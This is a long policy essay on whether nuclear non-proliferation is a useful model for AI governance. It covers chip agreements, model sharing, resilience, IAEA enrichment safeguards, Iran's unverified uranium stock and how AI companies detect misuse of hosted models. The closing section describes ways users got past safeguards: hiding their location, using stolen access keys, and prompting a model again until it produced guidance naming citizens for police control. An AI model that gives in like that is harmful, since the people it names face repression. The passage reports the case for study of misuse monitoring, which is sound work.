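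A capability threshold also does little about misuse of models that fall below it. The disinformation campaign in Klyman and Piliero's example needs only a model that writes good emails. For ordinary models like that, the terms would have to forbid particular uses, and someone would have to check for those uses.

Robichaud finds some reassurance in the history of nuclear rules, which started weak and became stronger only after about three decades, India's nuclear test and the discovery of a secret programme in Iraq. He thinks weak rules for AI could improve in the same way if there are warning signs. But AI has moved much faster than nuclear technology did, so if its rules took as long to improve, inspectors might spend most of that time checking the wrong things.

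### Why recipients might refuse

Belfield acknowledges that critics could call a chip agreement unfair for the same reason as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because both allow only some states to have a dangerous capability. He says Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are large chip importers, could resent the limits. The United States had already drawn such lines in the AI Diffusion Framework. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework left most countries in a middle group between close allies and embargoed states.

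Supporters of sharing reply that unequal terms can still be worth accepting. Nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, even though it lets a few of them keep nuclear weapons. But one of the studies Hatz reviews argues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further proliferation, and that an AI agreement will have no similar basis until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

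O'Keefe would give recipients a leading role in deciding which benefits they get. He notes that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's sharing programmes have fallen short of their promises, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. China has since launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to Tsinghua CISS, some in Washington see the organization as a response to Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains. A government with a second supplier can demand better terms from the first or ignore its conditions.

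Recipients also have to believe that the supplier will deliver. Foreign customers had no part in the June 2026 order that cut them off from two of Anthropic's models, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that more such restrictions may follow. Washington later eased the block on one of the models, but a government planning to run public services on an American model now has to allow for another cutoff. The power to switch off access makes hosted sharing safer for the supplier but less valuable to the recipient.

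*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the two sides could move in small, reversible steps, or place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if they broke the deal. It warns that these remedies might stop working if one country's AI became so strong that the country could break its promises with little consequence. The essay also distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, which would mean giving other countries a say over how the most advanced models are built and used. According to the essay, a country like China would probably give up its own frontier programme only in exchange for power.

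An independent referee would address a different complaint, that the supplier writes the rules, looks for violations and decides the punishment. In November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The IAEA has also addressed the fear of a cut-off more directly, by keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. A member in good standing can buy fuel from it if its normal supply fails for political reasons. A comparable reserve for AI might be a capable but older model, hosted by a neutral body, that no single government could switch off. Somebody would have to pay for the computers, and the neutral body would need to watch for misuse as closely as the companies do.

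## The case against the nuclear comparison

Withholding models and sharing them under safeguards both depend on controlling something that other countries can't easily get for themselves, as nuclear suppliers do with fuel and enrichment technology. Some critics of the nuclear comparison think AI has no equivalent that anyone can control for long. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread, and would put more effort into preparing for that than into preventing it.

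### Three differences

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both research defence technology, made this case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They first argue that AI has wider uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is still the bomb. AI is useful in almost every industry, and even armed forces will probably use it more for tasks like decision support than in weapons. A model might help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might a larger supply of physics PhDs, and governments don't regulate advanced degrees like weapons. The comparison with PhDs is limited, though, because a model can be copied in minutes while a physicist takes years to train.

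The second difference Horowitz and Kahn identify is that AI has no input like enriched uranium, which suppliers can deny to others. Chips come closest. Both they and Belfield accept that a handful of companies dominate the chip supply chain, but Horowitz and Kahn expect this to be temporary, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips. Smugglers already get around the controls, and better algorithms can do more with the same hardware. A trained model is also software, which its owner usually wants to sell as widely as possible.

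Finally, AI's strategic value rises gradually with its performance, as with combustion engines. A mediocre AI model doesn't transform a country's position in the world the way even a crude, outdated bomb does. Fear of an Iranian bomb led Israel and the United States to strike Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Horowitz and Kahn allow for one possible exception, a future superintelligence that gives its creator a lasting lead.

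The nuclear regime has been described as "essentially an export cartel", which works only if outsiders can't get the goods elsewhere. If open-weight models that trail the leading ones are good enough for most commercial, criminal and military uses, a cartel of the leading companies would control very little of the AI capability that matters.

This overstates how tight the nuclear cartel was, as CIRUS and Iran's secret centrifuges showed. Nuclear export controls slowed some countries without stopping them, and Horowitz and Kahn concede that controls on AI can also provide "a window of time". They reject using controls to lock a technology down completely.

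Critics of the nuclear comparison prefer to base AI governance on bodies and agreements that manage widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under this approach, existing regulators of bank loans, consumer products or weapons testing would add AI standards to their rules. Such standards work best on companies that want to comply. An airline has good reasons to meet international safety standards, but somebody planning a cyberattack gains nothing from using a certified AI model. The Food and Drug Administration also withholds new drugs from the market until their makers have shown that they are safe and effective.

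### A capability that keeps getting cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner is more worried about misuse than Horowitz and Kahn are. She agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that advanced models could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she disagrees that the right response is to deny access to these models over the long term.

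Toner's argument distinguishes between tracking the most advanced models and preventing misuse. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government that wants to keep track of the frontier can watch a few huge computing centres. Misuse, however, depends on a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. Once one developer has reached that level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Suppose the first such model costs $100 million to train and the cost falls tenfold each year. After three years, anybody with $100,000 could train one. According to Toner, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

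Toner asks readers to imagine that each year a bomb needed less uranium, at a lower level of enrichment. At first, inspectors would only need to track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year the inspections would become more invasive and less effective. Toner thinks dangerous AI capabilities have become easier to build in this way, although real bombs have not.

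Her argument is in tension with the claim that AI's value is gradual. A somewhat better model is somewhat more useful to a state competing with other states, but a terrorist who needs help with one pathogen either gets enough help from a model or doesn't, which is closer to having or not having a bomb. On this point the nuclear comparison fits misuse better than Horowitz and Kahn suggest, but the falling cost still makes the capability much harder to contain than a bomb.

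Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what is coming and can prepare for it. Against cyberattacks, she suggests helping infrastructure operators rework their security, using the best models to build defensive tools before attackers have similar models, and planning for recovery. Against biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease surveillance, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

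The buffer can also be lengthened. Toner supports keeping the newest models private for months or years before equivalents become openly available. She wants better forecasts too, for example from trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. An earlier warning gives defenders more time even if the capability spreads on the same date.

### Defences spread across society

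Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, start from the same expectation that highly capable models will remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. Resilience here means society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whichever model or person causes it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calling nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. If somebody steals or publishes one model's weights, the barrier is gone. A society that has secured its software, screens DNA orders and keeps spare hospital capacity can lose one of these defences and still have the others.

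They also explain why governments neglect resilience. Resilience takes ordinary policymaking across many agencies, which the US federal government has become slow at. Intervening at a few AI companies is easier to justify. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that a focus on keeping models from bad actors can draw money and political attention away from improving cybersecurity, and can concentrate power in a few companies and agencies.

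### Whether the defences arrive in time

Project Glasswing was an early test of these ideas in cybersecurity. Anthropic started it in April 2026, giving a small group of organisations, including Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, access to Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, Mythos and other new models have since sped up the discovery of flaws, but not the repairs.

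Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain in *Beyond Glasswing* that repairs are slow partly because developers have to test each patch in case it breaks something. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world. The organisations that use the software then have to test the patch again while keeping their own systems running. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities have long spent too little on security and got away with it partly because skilled human attackers were scarce, a protection that cheap AI attackers would remove.

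The problem may also be growing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, and warns that attackers face fewer barriers to automation than defenders do. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that US critical infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks.

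Kapoor and colleagues argue that slow human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. A serious difficulty for this argument is that the same slowness delays defences. A hospital that takes three years to adopt a useful AI tool may take as long to secure its network, while a criminal gang can adopt new tools without a formal procurement process. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, predicting that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, which would leave much less time to adapt.

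Biological defences could take longer still. A software company can send a fix to millions of phones overnight, but a new vaccine needs testing, manufacturing and people willing to take it. Some of Toner's proposals, such as stockpiling masks or screening DNA orders, could be in place within a couple of years if governments paid for them. A universal flu vaccine may take longer. Resilience that limits the damage from most attacks is also not enough if one attack causes a pandemic. Toner concedes that her strategy may not prevent catastrophe if AI advances very quickly or the necessary changes are too hard.

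A delay can help even if it is too short to finish preparing. Suppose a hospital network needs three years to secure its systems. If attackers get a dangerous model immediately, the network is exposed for three years. A one-year delay cuts this to two, provided the network starts work at once. If it waits until the model is public, it is still exposed for three years, starting later. Ee and Kraprayoon compare that outcome to China's experience with Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but the country used weaker vaccines and too few elderly people took them, so many died once the controls ended.

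Ee and Kraprayoon note that delay holds back beneficial uses, makes a developer's claims about its model harder to verify, and divides the world into those with access and those without. Even so, most of the critics accept some delay. Toner has found that many people who advocate nonproliferation, when pressed, also want only a year or two of delay. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread indefinitely, and she disagrees with them on that point.

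### What the comparison can still teach

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting American policy. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop advanced AI. A few months later, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The comparison suggests that the main task is to build the technology before a rival does, but much of the danger Gibbons describes comes after it is built. An American president can order a nuclear strike that kills vast numbers of people within half an hour, whereas the head of an AI company releases a model that other people may later use to cause harm. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing such a capability to the public.

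Gibbons does find the comparison useful in one respect, because both technologies leave enormous decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. A government could similarly ask whether one chief executive should be able to release a dangerous model alone.

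Hatz goes further in defending the analogy. She finds in her review that researchers often learn from nuclear history without copying its institutions. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, which help them describe how rivalry over AI differs from the Cold War. They also find precedents for ambitious ideas, such as the physicist Niels Bohr's appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy. Researchers can even learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI, if they work out why it would fail.

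In one of the works she reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord uses nuclear history to argue that AI will spread. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. Ord infers that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, important ideas about AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. He therefore warns developers not to postpone safety research in the hope of a long, secure lead.

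Hatz defends the analogy as a source of warnings and ideas, but her defence offers little support for an "IAEA for AI". Most of the studies she reviews that discuss such an agency also stress the idea's limits, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement. Gibbons worries about officials who take the comparison more literally than researchers do. Hatz answers that policymakers already use it, so researchers should keep examining it critically.

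### Sharing with defenders abroad

If a capability is going to spread, withholding it from another country can only delay its arrival there. The delay also holds back that country's defenders, who may run the same vulnerable software as American companies. That is a reason to share the capability early with foreign hospitals, utilities and software developers, even when a general release would be premature.

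Ee and Kraprayoon draw this conclusion themselves. They observe that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American companies, although important parts of the world's digital infrastructure are elsewhere. They want allied countries to receive trained staff and tested tools along with access to models. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe favors opening frontier models to as many kinds of defenders as possible, from corporate security teams around the world to graduate students and hobbyists.

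Horowitz and Kahn, by contrast, don't say which countries should get which models, and neither does Toner. Her view would fit with broad hosted access, but it doesn't support publishing a dangerous model's weights immediately, because that would end the buffer on the first day. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast discussion (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. That order of priorities would leave a formal sharing agreement for later.

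People abroad can get some of the benefit without access to the model. When Apple uses Mythos to find a flaw in the iPhone and then fixes it, customers in Kenya or Indonesia get the update too. A water utility with its own ageing control system needs more direct help. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest favouring capabilities that help defenders most, such as writing patches or listing every device on a network. A supplier could offer those abroad sooner than a model that is good at breaking into systems, although a tool that can repair a flaw may also help somebody exploit it.

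## How well inspectors detect misuse of enrichment

By weighing the uranium, inspectors can usually tell when some is missing from a modest enrichment plant that its owner declares and opens to them. This is harder at very large plants, and the methods fail when a state keeps inspectors out or builds a plant they don't know about. People who rely on the nuclear comparison and people who reject it often overlook these limits and treat enrichment as easy to monitor.

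### Quantities and deadlines

No plant can account for every gram of its uranium, so the IAEA decides in advance how large a loss its inspectors should be able to detect, and how soon. The amount, called the significant quantity, allows for the material a bomb-maker would lose in processing. The deadline depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, and the deadlines from the 2001 edition.

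| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Deadline for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | One month |

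The IAEA's deadline for detecting diverted highly enriched uranium is longer than the time a state needs to turn it into bomb parts, so inspectors could meet the deadline and still arrive after the parts were finished. The IAEA may also allow itself more time in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

Some critics think the quantities are too large. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower, or near 3 kg for the uranium. The figure for low-enriched uranium may also be too large. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculate that an ideal plant could make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from 0.6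 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5%. That contains 30 kg of uranium-235, well under the 75 kg that inspectors look for. A real plant would waste more uranium, especially if its operator had converted it in a hurry.

### Counting the inventory

The state first describes the plant's layout and equipment, and inspectors check the description against the building during construction and throughout the plant's life. The operator also takes a physical inventory, usually once a year, listing every container of uranium with its weight and enrichment. Inspectors then weigh some of the containers, hold radiation detectors against them and send samples to a laboratory.

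Inspectors can measure a random sample of containers instead of all of them and still have a known chance of finding a theft. Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each with 15 kg of uranium-235. Somebody who wanted 75 kg would have to empty five of them. If inspectors pick 37 containers at random, they have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the emptied ones. Picking five is enough for a 20% chance. The IAEA uses 90% and 20% as its "high" and "low" detection levels when it plans inspections, so a check planned at the low level would miss such a theft about 80% of the time.

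The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise an emptied container when they measure it. A simple detector will expose a container filled with sand. But if a thief has taken 1% from each of several hundred containers, inspectors need precise scales and laboratory analysis, so they use quick checks on part of the sample and accurate ones on the rest. A state with several plants can also hide a gap at one during an inspection by borrowing uranium from another.

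### The material balance

Inspectors use the physical inventory to calculate a material balance. They add the uranium that arrived during the period to the uranium present at the start, then subtract what left and what is there at the end. The remainder is called "material unaccounted for".

Suppose a plant receives 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing about 7,110 kg of uranium-235. It starts the year with 500 kg of uranium-235 on site, ships out 7,000 kg in its product and waste, and ends the year with 590 kg. The material unaccounted for is 500 + 7,110 − 7,000 − 590, or 20 kg.

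Those 20 kg may not be missing, because every scale and detector has some error. For enrichment plants, the IAEA expects this error to have a standard deviation of 0.2% of the material handled, a value it set in the 1970s from operating experience. For this plant, 0.2% is about 14 kg. If nobody has taken anything, the material unaccounted for will be within 14 kg of zero in about two years out of three.

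Inspectors therefore need a threshold for raising an alarm. If they want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have to set it at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 23 kg, so the 20 kg would not trigger it. Because measurement errors may hide part of a real loss, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is thus 3.29 standard deviations, or about 47 kg.

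The physicist Edwin Lyman gives the same formula in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), a paper about safeguards on plutonium and uranium plants. He notes that the IAEA once used it as an official standard and later appears to have dropped it, perhaps because the results were embarrassing. For a large Japanese plant that separates plutonium, an earlier estimate put the smallest detectable loss at 246 kg a year, enough for more than 30 bombs.

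Enrichment plants do better, but the same problem appears as they grow, because the measurement error is a percentage of the uranium handled while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same.

| Natural uranium received in a year | One standard deviation | Loss detectable with 95% probability | Chance of detecting a loss of 75 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 14 kg | 47 kg | Over 99% |
| 3,000 tonnes | 43 kg | 140 kg | About 55% |
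| 6,000 tonnes | 85 kg | 281 kg | About 22% |

With a 0.2% error and one balance a year, accounting alone no longer meets the 95% standard once a plant processes about 1,600 tonnes of natural uranium a year. The largest plant in the table is about the size of the commercial plant that Goldston and colleagues use as their model, which could fuel about 30 large reactors. The smallest plant in the table could fuel about five.

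Operators can shorten the period between balances, so that less uranium passes through in each period. This makes a sudden large theft easier to detect. It helps less against somebody who removes a little every month, because part of the instruments' error is the same each time, and repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it. Inspectors also add up the results from successive periods to look for a trend.

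A large discrepancy doesn't prove theft, and finding the cause can take far longer than the deadlines allow. Lyman describes a Japanese plutonium fuel plant where the material unaccounted for reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed that plutonium powder had stuck inside the equipment, but its instruments couldn't measure the residue accurately enough for the IAEA to rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open. After the dispute became public, the operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing the equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the figure to less than 10 kg.

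In Britain, a pipe at the Thorp reprocessing plant, a declared plant with good instruments, leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium for some eight months before anyone noticed. The accountants found the first sign of it, before the safety staff did. The IAEA expects an accounting error two and a half times as large at a plutonium fuel plant as at an enrichment plant, and five times as large at a plutonium reprocessing plant, so neither case shows that uranium accounting is equally poor. But both show that a deadline for detection doesn't guarantee an explanation by then.

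### Seals and cameras

Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has touched the material they measured. The simplest seals are single-use and have a unique number and pattern. Inspectors attach them with a wire loop and later check them for tampering. More advanced seals run light through a fibre-optic loop and record each time somebody opens it, and some can send these records to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna.

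If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors can accept the earlier measurement without reopening the container. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Seals also make it harder for a state to deceive inspectors by moving uranium between plants, since the same container would have to appear in two places.

A broken seal doesn't show that anyone has stolen uranium, because a worker may have damaged the seal by accident or had to open the container in an emergency. Inspectors measure the contents again to find out, so they still need access to the plant.

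### Unannounced visits and enrichment monitors

A perfect material balance would still miss two kinds of misuse. An operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it and remove it without any of it appearing in the accounts. Or it could enrich declared uranium well beyond the permitted level. The balance would still close as long as the uranium stayed on site, because the plant would hold the same amount of uranium-235, only more concentrated.

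Wood and colleagues' warning about rapid conversion applies most strongly to large plants. Goldston and colleagues model a plant with eight separate units of ten cascades each. An operator who changed the pipes in one unit, and fed it with reactor-grade uranium from the other seven, could make enough weapons-grade uranium for 12 bombs a month. With ten days' worth of reactor-grade uranium already in store, the figure rises to 17. If the operator converted all eight units and had a month's production in store, it could make enough for 13 bombs in three days. These figures exclude the time needed to change the pipes, and Goldston and colleagues offer them only as a rough guide. Even so, an inspector who checked such a plant once a month could arrive too late.

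At some plants, inspectors have a limited right to make unannounced visits and enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, where they can compare the pipes with the approved design. This would make it hard for an operator to hide changes to the connections between cascades. But inspectors can't visit every time part of a plant shuts down, and an operator could claim that the work was routine maintenance.

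Instruments can monitor the plant the rest of the time. An on-line enrichment monitor is a radiation detector that inspectors attach to the outside of a pipe. It measures the amount of uranium-235 in the gas to within a few percent, while temperature and pressure sensors show the total amount of uranium. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the enrichment level. The model plant would need 24 monitors, one each for the feed, product and waste of every unit. In January 2016, the IAEA announced a monitor of this kind to check Iran's commitments under its nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers.

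Enrichment monitors need to be combined with scales that continuously weigh the cylinders connected to the plant. Inspectors could then calculate the plant's uranium balance almost in real time, and they would see the normal flow drop if an operator diverted a unit's gas into new pipes. But the operator shares control of the scales, so their readings aren't fully independent. Goldston and colleagues would add flow meters under IAEA seal, seals on any valves an operator could use to connect cascades in a new way, and detectors for hydrogen fluoride. Cutting into the pipes would release some uranium hexafluoride, which quickly forms hydrogen fluoride in moist air.

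All these instruments would need very low false-alarm rates. If leaking valves or faulty sensors regularly triggered inspections of a commercial plant, inspectors would spend much of their time on innocent faults, and the operator would have good reason to object.

### Swipe samples

Small amounts of uranium settle on surfaces near enrichment equipment, and inspectors can collect them by wiping a wall or pipe with very clean cotton cloth. Inspectors work in pairs, one handling the cloth and the other assisting. They may first wipe their own hands and clothes so that the laboratory can recognise any particles they brought with them.

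The laboratory looks for particles around a thousandth of a millimetre across and measures the isotopes in each one separately, because an average would hide a small amount of misuse. If a swipe contained ten thousand particles of reactor-grade uranium and three of weapons-grade uranium, the three would hardly change the average enrichment, but measuring them individually would show that somebody had made or handled weapons-grade material.

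Swipes can also reveal work that ended before the inspectors arrived, which cameras and enrichment monitors installed later cannot do. However, a few particles show how far the uranium was enriched but not how much was made, and they may have come from a brief fluctuation in the plant or from contaminated equipment. Inspectors still have to ask the state for an explanation and check it against the plant's records.

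### Plants that inspectors don't know about

All the methods above depend on inspectors knowing where to look. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites while it pursued a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The inspectors learned the extent of that programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

The IAEA responded in 1993 with a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures, such as taking swipe samples from places inspectors could already visit, needed no new treaty. Others required states to accept more intrusion, and for these the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. The model allows sampling both at particular sites and across a wide area. Wide-area sampling might pick up particles from an unknown plant, but the IAEA's governing board must first approve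 the method and procedures.

The Additional Protocol applies only in states that accept it. According to Hiroshima for Peace, 45 countries with a full safeguards agreement did not have it in force in the early 2020s, and for them the IAEA could draw conclusions only about declared material. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that even the protocol could not ensure that inspectors would find every undeclared activity.

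Lyman uses that admission to argue for better accounting at declared plants. About three quarters of the enrichment work has already been done on reactor-grade uranium, so a secret enrichment plant that used stolen stock could be a quarter of the size or finish in a quarter of the time. If inspectors can reliably detect thefts from declared plants, a cheating state must also mine or import its uranium secretly, which gives inspectors more chances to catch the state.

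He also worried that the IAEA was moving in the opposite direction. Once the agency concludes that a country has no undeclared activity, it can reduce some of its routine checks there. This saves money for harder cases, but a wrong conclusion about secret plants can then weaken the inspection of known ones.

### Iran without inspectors

Until June 2025, inspectors kept track of a large stock of highly enriched uranium in Iran, despite years of disputes. On 12 June, Iran declared a further enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing campaign by Israel and the United States began that day, and the inspectors never got there. Over 12 days, the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

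The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025 for their safety. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to up to 60% was 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. If all of it was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

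This material needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. For every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium it started with, a perfectly efficient plant would have only about four left to remove. The IAEA's normal deadline for detecting a diversion of such material is one month. By November 2026, the agency had been unable to check Iran's stock for about 17 months. It could not establish how much uranium remained, in what form, or where, or confirm whether Iran had stopped enriching.

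The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Diplomats believed the new enrichment plant was in the same tunnels, but according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know in November exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Iran had declared the plant, so it was not formally secret, but inspectors knew little about it beyond its existence.

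Attempts to restore inspections have repeatedly stalled. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought new attacks on nuclear sites. In June, after the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions.

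As of mid-November, inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr. Iran has cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear work as reasons, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The security concern is understandable after two wars in which Iran's nuclear sites were attacked, but a government hiding uranium could give the same reason. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

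### Physics and access

Nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements that don't depend on what the operator tells them. At a plant that handles 1,000 tonnes a year, inspectors with full access can detect the loss of less than 1% of the uranium-235. At larger plants they need to combine several methods, because measurement error could hide more uranium-235 than a bomb requires.

Without access, inspectors lose most of this precision. The state can stop the monitors, remove the seals and turn off the cameras, but its refusal to let inspectors in is hard to miss. The IAEA lists denying inspectors access among the "anomalies" that may point to misuse or keep the agency from ruling it out. Everyone on the agency's board knew that Iran was keeping inspectors out, but they couldn't tell from this where the uranium was, and they disagreed about what to do.

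If Iran let inspectors return, the result would depend heavily on the state of the uranium. If the cylinders were intact and inspectors could measure their contents with the same 0.2% error as at an enrichment plant, they could detect a shortage of about 2 kg of uranium-235, ignoring any error in the original estimate. An intact stock close to the 2025 figure would be good evidence that accounting can recover from a long gap, at least for this material.

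By the same calculation, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect is much larger if the attacks broke the cylinders and mixed the uranium with rubble. The IAEA expects an error of about 25% in the material balance for a store of nuclear waste. If that error applied to the whole stock, inspectors could not reliably detect a loss smaller than about 218 kg of uranium-235, more than eight significant quantities. They might never be able to tell whether a missing bomb's worth was under a collapsed tunnel or had left the site.

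Swipe samples from the new Isfahan plant could show whether Iran had enriched uranium there and to what level, unless it had removed or thoroughly cleaned the equipment. Inspectors could also check the building against its design and begin to monitor any centrifuges. They would need wider access and probably several years to rule out another enrichment plant elsewhere.

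## How well companies detect misuse of hosted models

Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium once the state kept them out. A company that hosts its own model is harder to shut out. Its main problem is finding a few harmful requests among an enormous number of ordinary ones. Since 2025, the largest AI companies have caught spies, criminals and propagandists this way, but often after the damage had begun, and nobody knows how many they missed.

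### From sign-up to ban

Companies first check users when they open an account. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve users in China or Russia, yet both have repeatedly banned people there who had hidden their location. Nationality is even harder to establish. When an export-control order in June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Claude Fable 5, the company suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell who was foreign, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Stolen credentials bypass the check because they belong to a customer who has already passed it. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an activist hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on other customers' access keys.

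Developers also train the model to decline harmful requests, which works best when the harm is obvious. Claude turned down nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware. Refusals become much less reliable when people spread harmful work over many requests that each look innocent. Some users also succeed by asking again. In a case that Anthropic linked to Chinese local security services, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for police control.

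Classifiers work during the conversation and can stop it before the user gets a reply. Investigators analyse the stored logs later, and Anthropic also uses Fable 5's logs to reduce false alarms, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Logs are usually stored for 30 days, so if a campaign starts in January and nobody notices until April, the January requests may be gone unless something flagged them at the time.

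Once investigators are confident they have found misuse, they ban the accounts and may alert the authorities, the victims or other AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that the people behind a campaign may use different models at different stages. Each provider then sees only part of the campaign, so it is useful for companies to warn each other. A ban may not keep people out for long. After Anthropic closed the accounts of one illicit service in May 2026, the operator regained access within days.

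### Fable 5's classifiers

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer protections. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. It therefore relies heavily on Fable 5's classifiers to keep those abilities from the public. Anthropic trained the classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four groups.

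| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
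| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

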